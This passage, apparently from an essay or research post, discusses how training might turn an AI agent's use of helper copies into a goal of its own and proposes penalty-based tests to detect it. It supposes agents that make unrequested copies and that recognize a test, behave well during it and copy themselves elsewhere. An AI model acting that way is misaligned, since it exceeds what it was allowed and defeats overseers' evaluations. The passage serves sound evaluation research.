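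Training could also turn a means into a goal. If a developer rewards an agent thousands of times for jobs it finished with helpers, the agent may learn to start helpers out of habit, even when they are useless. People similarly keep saving long after they have enough. The agent would seem efficient until someone gave it a task that helpers couldn't help with.

Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent a task on which each extra copy lowers the score by five points and adds nothing, and explaining this clearly. An agent that cares only about the task would make no copies. If it makes them anyway, it has a habit or a goal that the task doesn't explain, and repeating the test with larger penalties would show how strong it is. The test should include a blind chooser for comparison and far more than six trials. About two dozen runs in each setting would usually be enough to detect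 a fall in copying from 80 to 40 per cent of runs.

An agent that recognized the test might refuse the copies during the test and make them elsewhere. Researchers would also have to search records of ordinary work for copies that served no task and nobody had ordered.
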